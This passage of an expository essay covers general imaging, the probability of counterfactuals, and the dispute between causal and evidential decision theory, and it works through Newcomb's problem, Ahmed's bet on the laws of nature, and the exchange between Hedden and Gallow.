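where T_A(v, w) is the share of v's probability that goes to w. The shares from each v add up to 1, and only A-worlds receive any. Lewis's original imaging is the special case where one A-world receives the whole of v's probability.

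Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* describes several ways to set the shares. One is to divide a world's probability equally among the A-worlds nearest to it. If w1 and w2 are equally near to w3, for example, each receives half of w3's probability of 0.3, and P_A(C) is 0.5 + 0.15, or 0.65. Another way is to use objective chances, so that T_A(v, w) is the chance, at v, of w given A.

The shares may depend on A and on the worlds, but not on P, which distinguishes general imaging from conditionalizing. In the example, moving 5/7 of w3's probability to w1 and 2/7 to w2 would reproduce the conditional probability of 5/7. But a believer who thought w1 and w2 equally probable would need shares of 1/2 each to reproduce her conditional probabilities.

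### Mixtures

A mixture of two probability functions is a weighted average of them. An even mixture of P1 and P2 gives each proposition the average of its probabilities under P1 and P2. A revision preserves mixtures if revising two functions and then mixing the results always gives the same function as mixing first and then revising. Gärdenfors proved that general imaging preserves mixtures and that every revision that preserves them is a case of general imaging.

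The proof uses the fact that any probability function P is a mixture of functions that each assign probability 1 to a single world, weighted by the probabilities P assigns to those worlds. A revision that preserves mixtures is therefore determined by how it changes these single-world functions. T_A(v, w) is the probability that w receives when the function for v is revised on A.

The function P in the example is an even mixture of P1, which gives w1 probability 1, and P2, which gives w2 probability 0.4 and w3 probability 0.6. If w2 is the nearest A-world to w3, imaging on A gives C probability 1 under P1 and 0 under P2. These average to 0.5, the same result as imaging P directly. If w3's probability is instead split equally between w1 and w2, the results are 1 and 0.3, which average to 0.65, again the same as for P. Conditionalizing P1 and P2 on A gives C probabilities of 1 and 0, which average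 to 0.5, but conditionalizing P gives 5/7.

The discrepancy arises because A is evidence about which part of the mixture is correct. Suppose the believer thinks P1 and P2 are equally likely to be the right description of her situation. P1 gives A probability 1 and P2 gives it only 0.4, so learning A should raise her confidence in P1 from 1/2 to 5/7. Conditionalizing includes this change, but imaging leaves the weights at 1/2 each because it treats A as something that comes about in whichever situation she is already in.

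Leitgeb uses the theorem to solve a problem about groups. Two people know that a basket contains an apple and a banana, or just a pear, or just an apple. The first person gives these possibilities probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the second gives each 1/3. A reliable informant tells them that there is no banana. If they conditionalize and then average their probabilities, the probability of an apple is 7/20, but if they average first, it is 1/3. Suppose instead that the informant loves bananas and would have taken any banana in the basket. They should then image, moving the probability of "apple and banana" to "just an apple". Whether they image or average first, the probability of an apple is 1/2, the same as their average before the news.

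This case qualifies Lewis's view that learners should conditionalize. Leitgeb argues that imaging can be the right response to news that the world has changed, provided the members of the group agree about the shares.

Uncertain evidence is harder for imaging. The obvious extension, Jeffrey imaging, images on the evidence and on its negation, then mixes the results according to how probable each has become. Suppose someone is certain that a match was cancelled and thinks it 50% likely that it rained. A glimpse of wet grass raises her probability for "It rained and the match was cancelled" to 0.6. Under Jeffrey imaging, with probability split equally among the nearest worlds, her probability that the match was cancelled falls to 0.9, although she has become more confident of something that implies it. This happens because imaging on the negation moves some probability to a world where it rained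 and the match went ahead. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Imaging Uncertainty*, prove that no way of splitting the probability prevents every such case, though they reduce the problem by extending a less familiar version of imaging in a different way.

### What general imaging loses

General imaging solves the problem of the untossed coin, but the probability of a counterfactual no longer always equals the probability of its consequent after imaging on its antecedent. In *Ordering Semantics*, Lewis counts the counterfactual A □→ C as true at a world when C is true at every nearest A-world, at least if there are finitely many worlds. If w1 and w2 are equally near to w3, then A □→ C is false at w3, because C is false at w2. The counterfactual is true only at w1, so its probability is 0.5, while P_A(C) is 0.65. The opposite counterfactual, A □→ not-C, is also false at w3 and has probability 0.2.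 The probabilities of the two counterfactuals add up to 0.7, whereas those of C and not-C after general imaging add up to 1.

In *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025) explain the other 0.3 by showing that the probability of a counterfactual behaves like a belief function, a measure that can assign weight to a set of worlds without dividing it among them. In the example, w1 has weight 0.5, w2 has 0.2, and the pair {w1, w2} has 0.3. The counterfactual's probability includes only weight assigned to sets of worlds wholly within C. General imaging divides the pair's weight between its members, so C gains 0.15.

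Two results hold for any finite set of worlds and any rule that selects, at each world, one or more worlds for each possible antecedent. A conditional is true at a world when its consequent is true at all the worlds selected there, and the revision divides each world's probability among those same selected worlds. First, the probability of the conditional is never higher than the revised probability of its consequent. Second, the two are equal for every antecedent and consequent only if the rule always selects exactly one world. Conditionalizing is one of the revisions covered, so the probabilities of these conditionals can't always equal the corresponding conditional probabilities.

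The second result strengthens part of Lewis's converse. Lewis's argument needs believers who are certain of a single world, whereas Flaminio and colleagues need only one believer, who gives every world some positive probability. But they consider only conditionals that are true when the consequent is true at all the selected worlds, and they leave open whether some other operator could represent more revisions. Lewis's converse covers any conditional with fixed truth conditions, but only if the conditional has to work for all believers.

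Lewis didn't always use the same worlds for evaluating counterfactuals and for imaging. In a later postscript he held that A □→ C is true wherever A and C are both true, but denied that imaging on A must leave an A-world's probability where it is. If some of w1's probability moved to w2, P_A(C) could fall below 0.5 while the counterfactual stayed true at w1. The first of the 2025 results doesn't apply to this combination of views.

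### Chance and the triviality of counterfactuals

Ordinary speech suggests the match is worth keeping. Someone who supposes he tossed a coin, and is unsure how it would land, will also say he is unsure whether it would land heads if he tossed it. Schwarz doubts that such remarks are much evidence for the match. On a theory from Lewis (1975) and the linguist Angelika Kratzer (1986), the "if" clause in "It's probable that if he tossed it, it would land heads" restricts the word "probable". The sentence then gives the probability of heads on the supposition that he tossed the coin, not the probability of a conditional proposition.

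Several philosophers have also tried to prove that the match is impossible. In a 2012 argument that Schwarz sets out, Leitgeb assumes that the probability of C on the subjunctive supposition that A is the expected chance of C given A. For example, a believer who knows a coin is fair should give heads probability 1/2 on the supposition that someone had tossed it. Now take a believer who is certain that w is the actual world.

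1. By the proposed match, her probability for A □→ C equals her probability for C on the supposition that A.
2. By the assumption about chance, the latter equals the chance of C given A at w.
3. She is certain of every truth about w, so her probability for A □→ C is 0 or 1.
4. The chance of C given A at w is therefore 0 or 1.

Since w could be any world to which someone gives positive probability, nobody could give positive probability to a world with a fair coin in it.

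Schwarz rejects step 2 because the assumption about chance fails for people who know too much about outcomes. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads. If you had bet on heads, you would have won, although the chance of winning was 1/2 before the toss. In another of his cases, a cat spends the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation is 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2, and in the morning the cat walks out unharmed. If the rooms were equally probable beforehand, the cat's survival makes it 2/3 probable that it really was in room 2, and in that case it did survive there. So on the supposition that the cat was in room 2, the probability that it survived should be at least 2/3, although the chance of surviving there was only 0.02. A believer who is certain of a whole world has far more information of this kind than anyone in these cases, so Schwarz concludes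 that the assumption about chance doesn't apply to her.

This is convincing for coins that someone has tossed. A coin that nobody ever tosses has no outcome to know, so it is less obvious what extra information the believer has about it. The match holds in that case only if there is a further fact about how the coin would have landed. Schwarz compares this to Molinism, the theological doctrine that God knows what would have happened in circumstances that never arise.

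He finds no formal obstacle to such facts. In the three-world example, one could replace w3 with two worlds, each with probability 0.15, that differ only in what would have been true if A had been true. One has w1 as its nearest A-world and the other has w2. Every world now has a single nearest A-world, and Lewis's original imaging gives C probability 0.65. The conditional is true at w1 and at one of the new worlds, so its probability is also 0.65.

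Schwarz thinks the difficulty is explaining why the two new worlds should have equal probability. Anyone who knows that an untossed coin is fair should give probability 1/2 to its landing heads on the supposition that someone had tossed it. But if how the coin would have landed is logically independent of the chances and of everything else that actually happens, it is unclear why knowing the chances should settle how confident to be that it would have landed heads.

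## Causal expected utility and the dispute with evidential decision theory

If "If I did A, O would result" always had the same probability as O given A, evidential and causal decision theory would never disagree. Evidential decision theory weights the value of each outcome O by P(O|A). In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Stalnaker suggested using the probability of a counterfactual instead. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978:

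U(A) = the sum, over the possible outcomes O, of P(A □→ O) × V(O).

Lewis's triviality proof shows that no meaning for □→ that is the same for all believers can guarantee that the two weights agree. The proof doesn't show which weight is rational to use.

In many decisions the two weights, P(O|A) and P(A □→ O), are equal. When A is true, A □→ O is normally true exactly when O is, so P(O|A) equals the probability of A □→ O given A. The weights therefore differ only if learning that she does A would change the agent's confidence in the counterfactual, as it would in Newcomb's problem. There, "If I took one box, I would get a million" is true exactly when the million is in the box. An agent who is equally likely to take one box or two gives this counterfactual a probability of 0.5, but a probability of 0.99 given that she takes one box.

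### Three formulas

Gibbard and Harper's formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. Lewis proposed a more general formula in 1981, based on dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. His example is a cat called Bruce, whom he can brush, stroke or leave alone, and who may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. On one hypothesis Lewis has full control over the purring, and on another Bruce stays silent whatever Lewis does. "If I leave Bruce alone, he won't purr" belongs to both, so only the whole pattern of counterfactuals expresses dependence or independence. Three acts with three possible results each make 27 patterns. Lewis's formula is

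U(A) = the sum, over the dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) × V(A and K).

The agent conditionalizes on the act within each hypothesis, but the act doesn't change the probabilities of the hypotheses. To allow for chance, Lewis lets the counterfactuals in K specify chances instead of outcomes, as in "If I tossed the coin, heads would have a chance of 1/2". The philosopher Brian Skyrms had proposed a similar formula in 1980, in which each K specifies the factors outside the agent's influence.

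The most general formula uses imaging:

U(A) = the sum, over the worlds w, of P_A(w) × V(w).

Gärdenfors supplied a general rule for revising P to P_A, but not a theory of choice. The philosophers Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce each used imaging to build one. Sobel had a version of causal decision theory by 1978, before Gärdenfors's paper appeared, and Joyce published his in 1999. As Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, both read imaging counterfactually. For Joyce, P_A(w) measures how likely the agent thinks w would be if she did A.

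Joyce's formulation makes it easy to compare the two theories, because evidential expected utility can also be written as a sum over worlds:

V(A) = the sum, over the worlds w, of P(w|A) × V(w).

On Joyce's view, under both theories an agent should evaluate each act by supposing that she performs it, and choose the act with the highest expected value under that supposition. Evidential theorists suppose the act indicatively, by conditionalizing, and causal theorists suppose it subjunctively. Joyce also proved a representation theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, some probabilities and utilities generate expected utilities that match those preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem yields either theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. Conditions of this kind therefore don't determine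 which sort of supposition an agent should use.

The three causal formulas make different assumptions about what is determinate:

| Formula | Weight | What must be determinate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper | P(A □→ O) | The outcome each act would have |
| Lewis | P(K) | The chances each act would give the outcomes |
| Sobel and Joyce | P_A(w) | Neither |

Gallow proves that the first two formulas give every act the same value if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, and each K is a conjunction of such facts. Each outcome must also consist of an act and a state, and must settle everything the agent cares about. The second and third formulas agree if there are always facts about what the chances would be, and imaging divides each world's probability according to those chances. The agent must also match her beliefs to known chances and have no evidence that bypasses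 them, such as a reliable prophecy.

Schwarz points out that Lewis's formula is a form of imaging. The share of world v's probability that goes to world w is P(w|A and K), where K is the hypothesis true at v. These shares can vary with the agent's opinions, which Gärdenfors's rule doesn't allow. But they satisfy his rule if K fixes the chances and the agent's credences follow them.

### Newcomb's problem by imaging

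Suppose the agent gives each act probability 0.5 and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Nothing she does now affects what is in the opaque box, so the box has the same contents in the nearest world where she chooses differently.

| World | Value | P | P imaged on one box | P imaged on two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One box, opaque box empty | $0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 |
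| Two boxes, million there | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, opaque box empty | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.5 |

U(one box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

U(two boxes) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Both values rise if she becomes more confident that she will take one box, because the million is then more likely to be there. At 90% confidence they are $892,000 and $893,000. But the difference is always $1,000, since imaging on either act leaves the probability of the million unchanged. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this difference either, though it strongly affects V. In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1986) calculates V as $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two when the predictor is right 90% of the time.

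This result depends on which worlds count as nearest. Gallow notes that when someone has taken both boxes and found only $1,000, many people can hear a true reading of "If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got a million". If the nearest worlds keep the predictor's success or failure fixed instead of the contents of the box, imaging on one box moves 0.495 from the last row of the table to the first, and 0.005 from the third row to the second. The million then has probability 0.99, and U(one box) is $990,000. By the same reasoning, U(two boxes) is $11,000. These equal the evidential values, so imaging favours two boxes only if the nearness relation holds fixed whatever the agent can't influence.

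Lewis argues for holding it fixed with a more general case. An agent can take or decline a small good worth g. She may also suffer an evil worth −e, which her choice doesn't affect, but taking the good would be evidence that the evil is coming. V favours declining exactly when

P(evil | take) − P(evil | decline) > g/e.

In Newcomb's problem, the good is the visible $1,000 and the evil is missing the million. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends declining the $1,000 if the probability of missing the million is more than 0.001 higher given that the agent takes the $1,000 than given that she declines it. Lewis says that declining is "to play the ostrich", because it only shields her from bad news about the million.

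Evidentialists can reply that the two theories recommend the same choice in realistic cases of this kind. Suppose a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent who notices her desire already has the evidence about her genes, so smoking gives her no further evidence. Lewis accepted this for fully rational agents, who know their own desires. But he thought a decision theory should also apply to people who know themselves less well.

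The reply doesn't apply to Newcomb's original problem, where evidentialists instead point out that people who take only one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can add that someone who expects to face the problem would be rational to become disposed to take only one box, even though taking only one box remains irrational.

### Where the causal formulas part

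In Gallow's example, you can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you took the bet, you would be certain to lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, neither "If you took the bet, you would lose $99" nor "If you took the bet, you would lose $100" is true. Both have probability 0, so Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the bet a value of 0, the same as refusing it. Lewis's formula gives it a value of −$99.50, because the chance of heads would be 1/2. Imaging gives the same value if it divides the probability equally between heads and tails.

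Sometimes there may be no fact even about the chances. Joyce asks what the chance is that an extra child you never actually have would grow up to be a dentist. He thinks the question has no answer. Lewis was uneasy about assuming that such chances always exist, and he recognized that his theory and Sobel's would differ if they didn't. Imaging can still assign a probability here, and Joyce requires only that it be no lower than the expected chance that the child would become a dentist, and no higher than one minus the expected chance that she wouldn't. If there are no such chances, these limits may exclude very little. Imaging is therefore more general, but in these cases it uses a probability that the facts don't determine.

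Another difference comes from the term V(A and K), which is undefined when "A and K" has probability zero. Lewis thought this would never happen to a rational agent, who may think a combination extremely improbable but shouldn't rule it out completely. That is a good answer if "A and K" is merely improbable, but not if it is impossible. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed how it could be impossible if dependency hypotheses are groups of worlds that imaging treats alike:

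1. At world w, the agent leaves a coin untossed. Imaging on a toss divides w's probability between heads-worlds and tails-worlds.
2. If w's group contained a world where she tosses the coin, imaging on a toss would have to divide that world's probability in the same way.
3. But a world where she tosses the coin is its own nearest toss-world, so it keeps all its probability.
4. The group therefore contains no world where she tosses the coin, and V(toss and K) is undefined.

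Sobel's formula still gives the toss a value. Lewis replied by rejecting step 3. The drawback is that an agent's other opinions can change when she supposes something she is already certain of.

In *The Faulty Signal Problem* (2018), Listwa builds on Rabinowicz's argument with a new counterexample, meant to prove that Lewis's theory gives no recommendation in a still wider class of decisions, those with what Listwa calls counterfactual asymmetries. Listwa also objects that Lewis's agent conditionalizes on her act and so still treats it as evidence, as evidential theorists do. Listwa concludes that a genuinely causal theory needs imaging. The objection describes Lewis's formula fairly, but using imaging instead often doesn't change what the theory recommends. If each K fixes the chances and the agent follows them, conditionalizing within K and imaging give the same probabilities.

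### Betting on the laws of nature

Imaging needs a nearness relation, and Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, argues that the usual one leads to terrible bets. In his example from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. Billy offers her two bets on D, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determined that she would now lower her hand. She chooses between the bets by raising or lowering her hand.

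| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie knows that if she lowers her hand, D is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, D is false and she loses $1. These payoffs are also the evidential expected utilities, so evidential theorists tell her to lower her hand.

On Lewis's account of nearness, the nearest worlds where someone acts differently have the same past as the actual world until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as the firing of an extra neuron, which breaks an actual law. Since D is about the distant past and the *actual* laws, Suzie's choice makes no difference to whether it is true at the nearest worlds. If p is her probability for D, then

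U(raise) = $10p − $1(1 − p) = $11p − $1

U(lower) = $1p − $10(1 − p) = $11p − $10.

Raising her hand is $9 better whatever p is, so causal decision theory recommends it, even though she is certain to lose the bet. She could win the $10 only in a world where a miracle makes her raise her hand after all. Ahmed concludes that raising it amounts to betting $1 at 10 to 1 that the actual laws will have been broken within five minutes, although she is sure they won't be.

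A causal theorist could object that two cells of the table aren't possible for Suzie, so she is choosing between losing $1 and winning $1. But those cells get positive weight as long as imaging moves probability to worlds with miracles. A causal theorist could also deny that anyone chooses freely if determinism is true. Ahmed replies that, with suitable prizes, the same conflict would arise if the laws only made a past state a good indicator of her act.

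Cian Dorr responded in 2016 by changing the nearness relation. On his view, if Suzie had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been slightly different. D would then have been false if she raised her hand and true if she lowered it, so U(raise) is −$1 and U(lower) is $1. With this change, the causal theorist gives the same advice as Ahmed.

Dorr has another case that supports this change. Frank has devoted his life to defending a deterministic system of laws, L, which is true. He would like to give $1,000 to charity, but is fairly sure that he won't. On Lewis's account, if he gave the money, L would be false and he would have devoted his life to a mistake. He would hate that, so by Gibbard and Harper's formula he should not give. On Dorr's account, L would still be true if he gave the money.

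But Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, shows that Dorr's account has a parallel problem. Suppose Frank has instead devoted his life to a highly specific hypothesis about the past. On Dorr's account, if he gave the money, the past would have been different and his hypothesis would have been false. Schwarz admits that this case is more far-fetched, but Dorr's account leads to the same kind of bad advice.

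Sobel's own definition of the conditional might seem to help with both cases. For him, A □→ B requires either that B is true and would remain so, or that B would come about as a causal consequence of A. Frank's having devoted his life to a mistake wouldn't be a causal consequence of giving to charity, so it doesn't count against the gift. Schwarz finds two difficulties:

- Suppose Frank is about to tell Tim whether L is true, wants Tim to believe the truth, and knows that Tim will believe him. On Lewis's account, if Frank denied L, L would be false and Tim would have a true belief *because* of what Frank said. The restriction doesn't exclude this outcome, so denying L still looks like a good way to inform Tim.
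- If the restriction excludes any possibilities, the weights can add up to less than 1. An agent who cares only about doing A, and gives every A-world value 1, could then find that doing A has an expected utility below 1.

Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false. He thinks it wrongly ranks acts by how they perform across a neighbourhood of possible worlds, when only the actual world matters. He compares this to betting on Roger Federer to beat Rafael Nadal on clay because an oracle says Federer will win 95% of their future matches, when the oracle has also said that Nadal will win all those on clay.

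The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because Suzie performs only one act in the actual world. To compare it with the other act, she has to suppose that she performs the other, and the dispute is about how to make that supposition.

A causal theorist who keeps Lewis's nearness relation can defend the bet in the same way as taking two boxes. Raising her hand pays Suzie $9 more whichever way D has been settled, and nothing she does can change D. This answer may persuade fewer people here than in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, including the causal theorists, preferred lowering the hand, and the case involves no fantastic predictor. A causal theorist who prefers Dorr's relation gets the popular answer, but then has to explain how the distant past can depend on Suzie's choice. Ahmed says that any theory on which all our acts *causally* affect the distant past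 isn't about causation at all.

### Hedden and Gallow

In 2023 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that decision theories based on counterfactuals differ from causal decision theory proper and are better. Gallow replies that causal decision theory was based on counterfactuals from the start, and that Hedden's three examples don't distinguish the two.

In the first example, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw yours, which takes some effort, it will deflect the other rock and break the window instead. Your throw would cause a good result, but you shouldn't bother, because the window will break anyway. All the standard causal theories imply this, and Hedden concludes that they are no longer based on the idea of choosing acts that are likely to cause good results. Gallow answers that the "causal" in their name refers to influence. Your throw would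 cause the breaking, but it wouldn't influence *whether* the window breaks.

The second example involves acts you value for their own sake. You can go for a walk or stay at home before dinner, and you also care whether dessert will be cake or jello, which is already settled. Hedden suggests that a causal theory would ignore the walk's own value, because a walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula includes this value, because V applies to the act and the dependency hypothesis together. Suppose the desserts are equally likely, and the values are 4 for a walk and cake, 2 for a walk and jello, 2 for staying at home with cake, and 0 for staying at home with jello. Then U(walk) is 3 and U(home) is 1.

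The third example resembles Ahmed's. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic, and you must take one of two bets on Q. Q is the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws, *whatever they are*, entail that you take bet 1. Bet 1 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if Q is false. Bet 2 wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 if Q is false. Hedden argues that a causal theorist must choose bet 2, because it pays more whether or not Q is true and you have no control over Q, whereas a counterfactual theorist will choose bet 1. Gallow replies that Q can't be a dependency hypothesis for Lewis, because Q is incompatible with taking bet 2.

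Gallow then works out Lewis's advice, assuming that the nearest worlds contain miracles. If you are going to take bet 1, it would win $1. If you are going to take bet 2, bet 1 would lose $10, because a miracle, not the laws, would have led you to take it. Bet 2 would lose $1 in either case. If p is your probability of taking bet 1, U(bet 1) is $11p − $10 and U(bet 2) is −$1, so you should take bet 1 if p is above 9/11 and bet 2 if it is below. Advice that depends on what you expect to do is odd, but Hedden's theory gives the same advice if it uses the same counterfactuals.

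Gallow is right that these examples don't separate the formulas, and Hedden says his only objection to Joyce is to the word "causal". But Hedden still disagrees with Lewis about chance. He thinks that if there is no fact about which outcome an act would have, there may also be no fact about what the chances would be. In such cases Lewis's formula has no suitable dependency hypotheses to sum over, and one of the replacements Hedden suggests is imaging.
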